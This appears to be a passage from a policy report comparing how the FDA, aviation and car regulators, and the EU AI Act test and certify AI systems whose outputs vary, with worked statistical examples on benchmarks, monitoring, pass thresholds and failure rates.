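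The symptom app directs people to act, and a mistake could kill someone, so it belongs near the severe end. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not change that. The FDA is also considering whether to treat patient-facing functions as riskier, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to this presumption because a tool that gives patients something to discuss at their next appointment differs greatly from one that tells them to change a dose today.

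An app's position on the grid can also change during a conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the patient keeps asking. A company would therefore have to classify the app by the way realistic conversations develop rather than by its first reply.

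The grid does not include a failure rate. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares it to the international standard for device risk, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. Lenz reasons that harm becomes more probable as human oversight falls, but an unsupervised device that errs once in a million uses could do less harm than a supervised one that errs once in a hundred. The grid is better understood as a guide to how much evidence a company needs. It is incomplete even for that purpose because, as Covington points out, the FDA does not say what evidence it would expect in each region.

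### Ten things to test

The next step, which the FDA calls benchmarking, is to run many standard tests without patients. Testers would examine the finished app, with its instructions, filters and documents, because a foundation model's own scores are weak evidence of how a product built on it will perform. The FDA lists ten elements, and a company would use those that suit its device. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the symptom app.

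| Element | A test for the symptom app |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Does it send a patient with a possible heart attack to hospital, without sending everyone? |
| Staying within its role | Does it refuse to prescribe, even when a patient pleads or tries to trick it? |
| Admitting uncertainty | Does it say so when the evidence is disputed or out of date? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it follow current guidelines, including those for pregnancy? |
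| Gathering information | Does it ask about breathlessness before deciding? |
| Handling numbers | Does it notice that a temperature of 400 degrees is impossible? |
| Communication | Can a patient with little education follow the advice? |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Does the advice stay the same when only the wording or the run changes? |
| Performance across groups | Does it work equally well for different dialects and ages? |
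| Acting as an agent | If it can book an ambulance, does it notice when the booking fails? |

The company would have to set its pass marks before testing. The judges, whether people or another language model, would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. Public test sets are a weak basis for testing because their questions may have been in the model's training data. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA asks whether outside organisations could keep secret test sets instead.

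### Repeated runs, paraphrases, order and long conversations

The element on robustness and reproducibility deals most directly with nondeterminism. According to Innolitics, it covers repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations. Each can reveal a different weakness, so testers would need to vary them separately.

In a hypothetical test, a 58-year-old man has pressure in his chest and an aching jaw, and should call an ambulance. Testers give an app his case in four forms, 100 times each. They score the advice and ignore its wording.

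| What the testers change | Correct advice in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 |
| He mentions his heartburn first instead of last | 94 |
| He says "a tight band" instead of "pressure" | 88 |
| He reveals the same facts over 40 messages | 71 |

The three failures in the first row come from randomness alone. The company could remove them by making the app deterministic, but this would not fix the failures in the other rows. A regulator who looked only at repeated runs would therefore reward companies for consistency, whether or not their advice was good.

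The difference between 97 and 94 could easily be due to chance. Testers would need about 750 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size. The drop to 88 is probably real, but it concerns only one phrase, so testers would need to test other phrases.

The last row shows why short tests can make a chatbot look better than it is. If the app had a 1% chance of losing track of the jaw pain at each message, it would have done so in a third of conversations by the 40th message, which a benchmark of single questions would not detect.

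To test every combination of 200 cases, five paraphrases, two orders and two lengths, with 20 runs of each, the company would need 80,000 conversations. Even if the app gave the right advice in all of them, it would have faced only 200 different cases. If those were a random sample of emergencies, the app could still get up to about 1.5% of other emergencies wrong.

The FDA does not say what score would be good enough. Lenz considers this the main gap, because a pass mark should follow from a device's design requirements, and the paper never discusses how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary. She thinks that question should be addressed before test methods.

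### Confirming the results in clinical use

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs with real patients, so the FDA proposes five forms of clinical confirmation. A company would choose among them according to the risk.

The least demanding method is a retrospective evaluation on old records. The company could give the app transcripts of calls to a nurse helpline and compare its advice with what happened to the callers. In a shadow deployment, the app would follow live calls without showing the nurses its output. Both methods use real patients without exposing them to the app's mistakes, but they suit a conversational device badly because the callers answered the nurse's questions, and the app might have asked different ones.

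Trained actors playing patients solve that problem, since they can answer whatever the app asks. They can also present the same case many times, which shows how the conversations vary. Alternatively, clinicians could judge how the app handles real cases, with or without knowing which answers came from the app. The most demanding test is a prospective study, in which patients use the app and researchers track what happens to them. Only this kind of study would show whether people follow the advice.

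A prospective study can still fail to detect rare errors. If 2% of the app's users have an emergency, a study of 5,000 patients would include about 100 emergencies. An app that missed 1% of emergencies would have a 37% chance of missing none of them. The FDA acknowledges that such studies may not have the statistical power of a traditional effectiveness trial and asks how large they should be.

### Which clinician is the standard?

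Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing a device with clinicians. The comparison could be with a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026).

The choice of comparator could decide whether a device passes. Suppose an expert panel would miss 1% of emergencies, the median helpline nurse misses 5%, and the app misses 3%. The app would fail against the panel but pass against the nurse. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has not settled whether to use generalists or specialists. The agency also asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, which could be a delayed appointment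 or no care at all. That comparison seems reasonable for someone with no doctor nearby, but it could justify a poor device wherever care is already bad.

The best argument for a human standard is that clinicians' answers vary too. Two nurses may give a caller different advice, and one nurse may judge the same case differently at the end of a night shift. If regulators demanded identical answers from the app, they would hold it to a standard that no clinician meets and might keep a safer service from patients.

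But a model's mistakes can be distributed very differently from a nurse's. The following table shows what happens if a patient with an emergency asks twice.

| Who gives the advice | Emergencies missed the first time | Missed both times |
|---|---|---|
| Two nurses whose errors are unrelated | 5% | 0.25% |
| An app that fails at random | 3% | 0.09% |
| An app that always fails on the same cases | 3% | 3% |

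A second opinion protects patients only if the second adviser is likely to make different mistakes. Different nurses make some of the same mistakes, because some cases are hard for everyone, but their mistakes overlap less than those of an app that gives the same answer every time. Randomness in the app's answers would help a patient who asks again, but only if the patient knows which of two conflicting answers to believe.

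A nurse's bad habit also endangers only that nurse's callers, while a faulty app update can endanger every user. If an app handled a million emergencies a year and an update raised its miss rate from 3% to 6%, it would miss nearly 600 more emergencies every week until someone noticed. The company could, however, correct the fault for everyone at once, which no hospital can do with its staff.

Human performance therefore seems a fair minimum standard for the total number of errors, but a poor guide to how many errors should be allowed to fall on the same kind of patient. A regulator could set a separate error limit for each important patient group and type of emergency, but this would catch only patterns that someone thought to look for.

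### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitored it more closely after release. Wilson Sonsini identifies three forms of monitoring in the FDA's paper. The company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after important changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or watch for drift, a gradual decline in performance as patients, data or the model change.

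Innolitics supports the trade and proposed something similar at the 2024 meeting. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a device in one population, can bankrupt a small company, and cannot reveal failures that nobody has predicted. The consultancy works for device makers, which would save money under the trade, but its point about versions is sound, because a study of one version provides little evidence about the model after it changes.

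Patients who use the device before monitoring reveals a problem bear the risk. Suppose the FDA authorises the symptom app believing that it misses 1% of emergencies, when it really misses 3%. If the app has 100,000 users a month, 2,000 of whom have emergencies, it misses 60 emergencies a month instead of the expected 20. Clinicians who review 500 random conversations a month will see about ten emergencies, and have only a 26% chance of seeing even one that the app missed.

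Reviewers would do better to focus on conversations where the app told someone with chest symptoms to stay at home, or to compare its advice with hospital records. The trade makes most sense for devices whose errors soon become visible, and least where the harmed patient goes to another hospital and the company never hears about it.

The proposal also depends on companies doing the monitoring. In an earlier consultation on AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, while industry groups opposed universal requirements, according to MedTech Dive. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out its ideas for monitoring. She also writes that the agency offered a similar trade in earlier guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

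The FDA is already running a smaller experiment, the TEMPO pilot, which lets selected companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

### When the supplier changes the model

Monitoring matters most when a device changes without its maker choosing to change it. According to the Norwegian Directorate of Health, as of November 2024 the FDA had approved no device that keeps learning in use. But a device built on another company's foundation model can change suddenly if that company updates the model.

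The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes and suggests contracts and technical controls. A contract could require the supplier to give advance notice or to let the device maker stay on one version. Staying on one version only postpones the problem, since suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, and the device maker must then move to a new model or close the service. Depending on the change, the FDA might require anything from a note in the device maker's quality records to advance authorisation. A predetermined change control plan could cover changes the device maker can foresee.

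Suppliers could also give the FDA a confidential file about their model, covering its training data, its known medical failures and their promises to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the FDA recognises that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

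If a supplier doesn't announce a change, the device maker has to find it by testing. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a test every night. Suppose the symptom app faces 1,000 simulated emergencies each night and normally misses ten. If the company investigates whenever the app misses more than 20, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every two years. An update that triples the miss rate to 3% would trigger the alarm on the first night about 97% of the time. An update that raises it to 1.3% would do so on only about one night in forty, so the company might take more than a month to notice. It could detect small changes sooner by adding up results over several weeks.

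A nightly test on fixed cases can detect only changes that affect those cases. If the new model handles chest pain as before but has become worse at recognising sepsis in children, and the test includes no children with sepsis, the nightly results will look normal. The test also won't detect a change in the patients. If a flu epidemic brings in thousands of people with unfamiliar combinations of symptoms, the app may fail more often while its nightly score stays the same. Clinicians' reviews of real conversations could reveal both problems, but more slowly.

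Provider groups told the FDA in October that developers, rather than hospitals and doctors, should answer for a device's safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate it, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. This argument is persuasive for changes in the model, which a hospital cannot see, but a hospital may be better placed to notice that its own patients have changed.

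### Should an AI system hold a licence?

The FDA's paper draws on three articles about regulating clinical AI: one by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), one by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). The second sets out a licensing framework. According to the FDA's summary, quoted by Eglovitch, two recent studies found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device regulation and proposed a system modelled on medical training, with licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

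The FDA proposes to use an exam and re-evaluation, as in the testing of clinicians, but would keep both within device law. A licence would normally define what the holder may do, and a board could restrict or suspend it after complaints. Clearance instead permits a company to sell a device for a stated use.

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The most basic objection is to the idea of competence itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to test defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to avoid broad claims of "competency" that suggest humanlike ability.

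This objection has merit because an exam tests only a sample of what a doctor must know. Examiners can generalise from that sample partly because they know which human abilities usually occur together. A doctor who can manage complicated heart failure can nearly always convert pounds to kilograms, but a language model that can do the first might fail at the second. Testing by task would reduce this problem. A supplier can also replace the model behind a device after it has been tested, whereas a doctor remains the same person after the exam.

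Utah has tried something close to supervised practice. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement that let the company Doctronic use its AI system to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. The pilot excluded some drugs, including painkillers and treatments for attention deficit disorder. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could handle that class by itself.

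On the FDA's grid, this system is highly independent, but many of its errors would be less serious than a missed heart attack. If physicians found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 mistakes in the next 10,000. A new doctor also begins with a limited period of supervision, but makes far fewer decisions afterwards. A fairer design might base the amount of review on the number of renewals the system will handle.

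The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has experimented without giving AI systems this kind of independence. In its AI Airlock, launched in 2024, selected companies work through regulatory problems with the agency and other experts, but they do not gain approval by taking part. The first five technologies included a tool that uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from official guidelines, and a service that monitors AI tools in hospitals. The agency can learn where its rules are hard to apply by working with actual products, while the FDA has so far asked for written opinions on a general scheme. But five products are too few to show whether one set of tests would work across all of medicine, which the FDA would need to know before adopting a common exam.

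## Certifying aircraft and vehicle software

The FDA has suggested an exam that would assess a medical device mainly by its answers. Aviation regulators judge software mainly by how engineers built it, because no realistic amount of testing could show that a flight control system is safe enough. US car regulators test the finished vehicle, and the law requires their standards to be objective.

Most of the safety-related AI in aircraft and vehicles recognises objects such as runways or pedestrians rather than generating text. These perception systems usually have fixed weights and no deliberate randomness. Their main problem is that they will encounter inputs nobody tested, not that their outputs vary for the same input.

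### From requirement to code to test

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual route to approval for aircraft software. It sorts software by the worst result of a failure, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety).

Suppose an aircraft needs software that sounds a horn when the aircraft is below 500 feet with the throttle back and the landing gear up. Engineers split this requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code directly from them. Reviewers then trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement, to check that nobody has left out a function or added an extra one.

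Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code they run. If no test reaches a line, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. For Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The horn's three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. In one test, all three conditions are true and the horn sounds. In the other three, only one condition is false, a different one each time, and the horn stays silent.

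A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image breaks this chain at the second step. "Find the runway" is a valid requirement, but nobody can describe the pixel patterns that make up a runway in enough detail for a programmer to code them. Instead, training adjusts millions of weights using example images, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

Engineers can still carry out the later checks, but they learn little from the results. The network's code is mostly short loops that multiply and add, and a single image can exercise nearly all of it. Engineers would get the same coverage with weights trained for an unrelated task.

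### Why testing cannot fill the gap

Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London, explained why testing cannot establish such a rate for software. By the zero-failure calculation, engineers would need to run the program for three billion hours without a failure. That would take 342,000 years with one copy running continuously, or 34 years with 10,000 copies. If the program failed and the engineers fixed it, they would have a new program and need to start the test again.

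Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much confidence a clean record justifies. Suppose engineers begin with no reason to favour one failure rate over another. After t hours without a failure, the chance of s more hours without one is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for a year without failure therefore has an even chance of a second failure-free year, but only about a 1 in 114,000 chance of a billion failure-free hours. Anyone who claims higher reliability needs strong evidence beyond the test.

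Following DO-178C produces evidence about how engineers built the software, but nobody knows how to convert that evidence into a failure rate, and the standard does not assign a rate to any of its levels. Supporters of machine learning can fairly point out that conventional software has not been proven to fail as rarely as once in a billion hours either. But conventional software has decades of service and a chain of reasoning that a reviewer can follow, which trained models mostly lack.

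Tests of a perception model fall short in the same way. If a runway detector gets 100,000 independent test images right, its error rate could still be 3 in 100,000. At ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, that rate would allow about one wrong image an hour. Designers can reduce the risk by combining several images, but the conditions that spoil one image often spoil the next, so this helps less than it seems to.

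### What aviation bodies propose for trained models

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the US and Europe, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. In its first report, the committee concluded that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. The committee has since been drafting a new standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe.

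EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from August 1, 2025 until mid-September. The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. Such a standard helps a company win approval only once a regulator accepts it, and neither the US nor the European regulator appears to have accepted this one by early December 2026. EUROCAE plans to publish, in June 2027, a separate analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

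The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first rulemaking proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal applies to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA intends to add generative AI later. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027. The framework is still a proposal and is not legally binding.

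EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". For the runway detector, the domain might be daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility. Engineers would write requirements for the data as well as the software. If they distinguished ten kinds of light, ten kinds of weather, twenty runway surfaces and ten distances, they would have 20,000 combinations to cover. They would then test the model on images they had not used to train it.

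This restores a chain of evidence from the requirement through the data to the trained model. The chain is weaker than the old one because it depends on listing the right conditions. If nobody listed runways beside solar panels, the detector could still fail there even if the data covered all 20,000 combinations well.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles rather than requirements. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA favours starting with simpler, lower-risk uses. It also tells the industry to avoid personifying AI, advice that fits poorly with the FDA's idea of testing devices as if they were clinicians.

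A language model with fixed weights would count as learned AI under the FAA's distinction, even though its answers could vary. A rule that allowed such a model would need to fix its weights and either control the sampling or limit the failure rate. EASA's current proposal excludes generative models, so the problem does not arise there.

### What "objective" means for a car

US carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards and tests some cars after they go on sale. By statute, each standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety and be stated in objective terms.

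The leading case on the last requirement is *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1972. Carmakers had challenged a standard that in practice required airbags and used a dummy to measure crash forces. The dummy's specifications allowed its neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on its head.

The majority held that NHTSA could demand technology that did not yet exist, but struck down the dummy's specification. It wrote that an objective test must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". NHTSA had promised not to penalise a carmaker if differences between dummies caused conflicting results. The court called this assurance "illusory" because it left compliance to the agency's judgement. Judge William Miller dissented on this point, as he thought "objective"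 should mean "measurable".

The majority's definition, read literally, would rule out any test of a system whose behaviour varies. But the court was dealing with an unreliable measuring instrument, and a reliable test can accurately measure a car that behaves inconsistently. If the car stops in time on nine runs and hits the target on the tenth, all ten measurements are accurate.

The majority's reason for the definition is harder to overcome. A carmaker faces large penalties if its cars do not comply, so it needs to know that the agency's tests will give the same results as its own. If a model fails one run in a hundred, the carmaker can test it honestly, see no failures and still have it fail the agency's test.

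### Every run or most runs

Carmakers and NHTSA have argued over this problem in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which covers automatic emergency braking systems. These systems detect a car or pedestrian ahead, usually with cameras and radar, and brake if the driver does not. They are perception systems rather than generative ones, and their results vary because of small differences in light, tyres, timing and sensor readings.

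The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires that a car not touch the vehicle ahead in any of the specified tests. In one test, the car approaches a stationary target at any speed between 10 and 80 km/h, and the driver does not brake. The tester has to hold the chosen speed only to within 1.6 km/h, and the air temperature can be anywhere from 0 to 40°C, so two runs of the same test are never exactly alike.

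Carmakers asked NHTSA to accept success on five test runs out of seven, similar to the agency's consumer rating programme, or on three out of five. Another suggestion was to let a car that failed its first run pass if it succeeded on the next three. NHTSA rejected all of these in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

The carmakers' best precedent was the ordinary brake standard, FMVSS 135, which allows up to six attempts in some tests. NHTSA replied that the standard allows those attempts because a human driver may need several tries to achieve the brakes' best performance. In the new tests, the system brakes by itself or a robot presses the pedal. The agency added that extra runs would not remove differences between test tracks, since every run at a given track is on the same surface.

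NHTSA also expected the technology to improve. In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target on every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models. The carmakers interpreted NHTSA's own test results differently. In one demanding test at 80 km/h, one vehicle avoided contact every time, but another did so in only two of five runs.

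The table shows how each rule would treat cars of different reliability, assuming that runs are independent.

| Chance of avoiding contact on each run | Passes 7 of 7 | Passes at least 5 of 7 | Passes 100 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8% | 65% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 48% | 97% | Under 0.1% |
| 99% | 93% | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The five-of-seven rule is very lenient, since a car that collides with the test target one time in ten would almost always pass. The every-run rule is stricter, and it becomes harder to meet as the number of runs increases, which the standard does not limit. Carmakers complained that NHTSA could keep testing until a car failed once. The agency answered that it would disregard failures caused by worn parts. That does not cover failures due to chance, because a car in perfect condition that succeeds 99.9% of the time still has about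 a 10% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs.

Neither rule states an acceptable failure rate. NHTSA could set one, but showing with 95% confidence that a car fails less than 1% of the time would take 299 runs of each test without a failure. A borderline car might also pass one series of runs and fail the next, so carmakers could challenge a statistical standard under *Chrysler* too.

The carmakers suggested another kind of tolerance, allowing contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA refused this too, estimating that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, 3 serious ones and one death each year.

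### False braking, and the delay to 2031

A system that brakes earlier to avoid every collision may also brake when nothing is there, which may cause a rear-end collision. The standard includes two track tests for false braking, one of which uses a steel plate in the road. These tests can catch a common fault but would almost never show a rare one. If a million cars each travel 12,000 miles a year and brake for no reason once in a million miles, together they will brake falsely 12,000 times a year.

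NHTSA uses a repeatable test for the danger it can stage on a track, but relies on recalls to deal with false braking. It argued that false braking arises in too many different situations for a fixed test, and that an investigation can consider all the circumstances of a particular fault. The Sixth Circuit objected to that kind of case-by-case judgement in a compliance test, but a recall depends on a different legal power.

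The every-run rule is still in place, although no carmaker has yet had to meet it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) postponed the effective date of the agency's November 2024 amendments. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), the industry's main trade group challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the court paused the case in February while the government reviewed the rule.

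On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, explains that 2025 models still had trouble "consistently avoiding contact" at high speed and in low light. The proposal would also clarify the speed tolerances and add a procedure for checking that a system detects its own malfunctions. The announcement mentions no change to the every-run rule, but the agency is asking for evidence on false braking and on whether the standard is practicable, so carmakers can raise the issue again. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) quotes the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay "unnecessary" and dangerous to road users.

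The same dispute may soon extend to self-driving cars. The Office of Management and Budget's federal rulemaking agenda includes a plan for NHTSA to identify driving skills and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". A system that plans its route through traffic can behave acceptably in many more ways than a brake can, so the agency would have to define success without requiring the same manoeuvre every time.

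### Hazards without a malfunction

Car engineers have long used ISO 26262, an international standard for dangers caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. It is poorly suited to perception systems, because a camera system can miss a white lorry against a bright sky even when every part works as designed.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either from the limits of a function or from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual load on a trailer. They then change the design or restrict where the system may operate, and test again. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The aim is to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable.

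The unknown hazards are harder to deal with, because finding them takes a great deal of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Simulation is faster, but it can include only hazards that someone has modelled.

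ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must set safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, use the evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the system after release. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues when a field needs guidance before a full standard is ready. US law does not require carmakers to follow it or ISO 21448, though a court could treat either as evidence of reasonable care.

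Unlike FMVSS 127, these standards let an engineer record a failure rate. However, they lack its clear pass-or-fail result, because two competent assessors could disagree about whether an argument is convincing.

### A simple monitor over a complex component

Another approach is to add a simple component that can override the complex one, which nobody can fully verify. Suppose an AI system steers and brakes a car, and a separate monitor program reads the distance to the nearest obstacle from radar. At 72 km/h, with half a second to react and firm braking, the car needs about 43 metres to stop. If an obstacle is closer than that, the monitor applies the brakes whatever the AI system has chosen. Engineers can trace and test the monitor's few lines of code in the traditional way. The monitor only vetoes bad choices, like the deterministic envelope proposed for medical software and unlike UpDoc's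 fixed dosing rule.

Monitors could also make extreme reliability easier to demonstrate. If the AI system makes a dangerous choice once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such choice in 100,000, the combination fails once in a billion hours. Testers could feasibly check each figure separately.

The multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. Suppose one dangerous choice in 1,000 has a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as heavy spray that blinds both the camera and the radar. The combination would fail about once in ten million hours, a hundred times more often than the multiplication implies. Butler and Finelli raised this objection in 1993 against systems that combine several separately written programs. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes about as much testing as showing directly that the whole system is safe.

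A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually brake, though braking for no reason creates the danger carmakers described to NHTSA. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its monitor might have to start a climb or return control to a pilot who is not expecting it.

Generative techniques are beginning to enter this field. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, Sathyam and Li (2025), who both work for the self-driving taxi developer Zoox, review the use of large general-purpose models to interpret a car's surroundings. They list hallucination and unfamiliar situations among the obstacles. If such a model produced a different path through a junction each time, a monitor could still check every path for speed and distance, because a path is a set of numbers. A language model that summarised weather reports for a pilot would be much harder to monitor because,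 as with written medical advice, numerical limits cannot be used to check what the text means.

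## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Aviation and car regulators are adapting rules they first wrote for other technology to cover trained models. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) was written for AI and treats variable behaviour as a normal problem to manage. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act that July, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks the Act addresses.

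The Act's main testing duties cover high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or law enforcement, and others because they affect the safety of a regulated product such as a medical device. The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. These duties normally don't apply to a general chatbot unless its provider offers it for a high-risk use. Aircraft and cars fall mainly under their own laws.

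### What counts as an AI system

Under the European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote.

Software that sorts job applications is outside the Act if it follows a rule that a programmer wrote, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence. It is an AI system if a language model reads each application and recommends whether to interview the person, because nobody wrote the rule it follows.

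The Act's definition of an AI system depends on how a system got its rules, not on whether its output varies. A trained model is an AI system even if it always gives the same answer, whereas the definition excludes a lottery program that draws random numbers exactly as a programmer instructed.

The boundary is less clear for expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The 2026 regulation lists them among the AI technologies that outside assessors may be qualified to check, with a separate entry for generative AI.

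### What "consistently" means

Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems to ensure that they "perform consistently" for their intended purpose. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit that purpose. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life.

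"Consistently" in Article 15 could mean that the same input always gives the same output, or that the failure rate stays steady. The second reading fits the text better, because the article applies the word to levels of accuracy and robustness, and a probabilistic threshold accepts some failures. But the term "probabilistic threshold" doesn't prove that the drafters had random sampling in mind, since a deterministic model also gets some inputs wrong.

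The difference matters to individual applicants. Suppose the hiring software handles 1,000 applications a month, of which 900 are clear cases and 100 are borderline, and each borderline applicant has a 50% chance of an interview each time the software runs. The number of interviews and the overall accuracy could be much the same every month, but if the company ran the software twice on the same applications, about 50 applicants would get a different result the second time.

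A provider could measure how often results change and set a limit of, say, 1%. The Act doesn't expressly require this metric, but rejected applicants could argue for it because Article 15 calls for resilience to inconsistencies within a system.

Setting the threshold beforehand stops a provider from choosing one that its results happen to meet. But the Act does not specify a sample size or confidence level. A provider with a 1% threshold could report 100 tests without an error, although that result is compatible with a 3% error rate.

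The 2026 regulation also made reproducibility one of the tests for whether an AI system is banned. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not release systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban extends to systems with other purposes if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate.

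If a prompt produces a banned image once in 200 attempts, a user who tries it 600 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. A court that required the image to appear on demand would exempt this system, even though a persistent user could reliably get one. The regulation's preamble suggests a statistical reading, because it treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, but it doesn't specify how much reduction is sufficient.

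### Who chooses the number

The provider of the hiring software chooses the metric, sets the threshold and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also state the software's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act does not set a numerical value for any of these steps.

The provider can then look for a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission says it reviews each finished standard and, if the standard reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

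Providers assess their own systems in nearly all the areas where AI is high-risk because of its use, including hiring. The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where a provider needs an outside body to do the assessment unless it has fully applied harmonised standards. A medical device goes through the procedure in medical-device law, which often involves a notified body, and the assessment includes the AI Act's requirements.

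Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the 2026 regulation, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also follows standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until such standards or specifications exist, the manufacturer will need an outside assessor.

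Leaving the threshold to providers makes sense, since an error rate that is tolerable for sorting applications could be intolerable in a device that detects strokes. But a provider profits from a lenient threshold. An authority that objected after the sale would have no legal figure to compare the threshold with, and would have to argue that it was not "appropriate".

### Late standards and new deadlines

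Standards could supply some of the missing detail, but most are unfinished.

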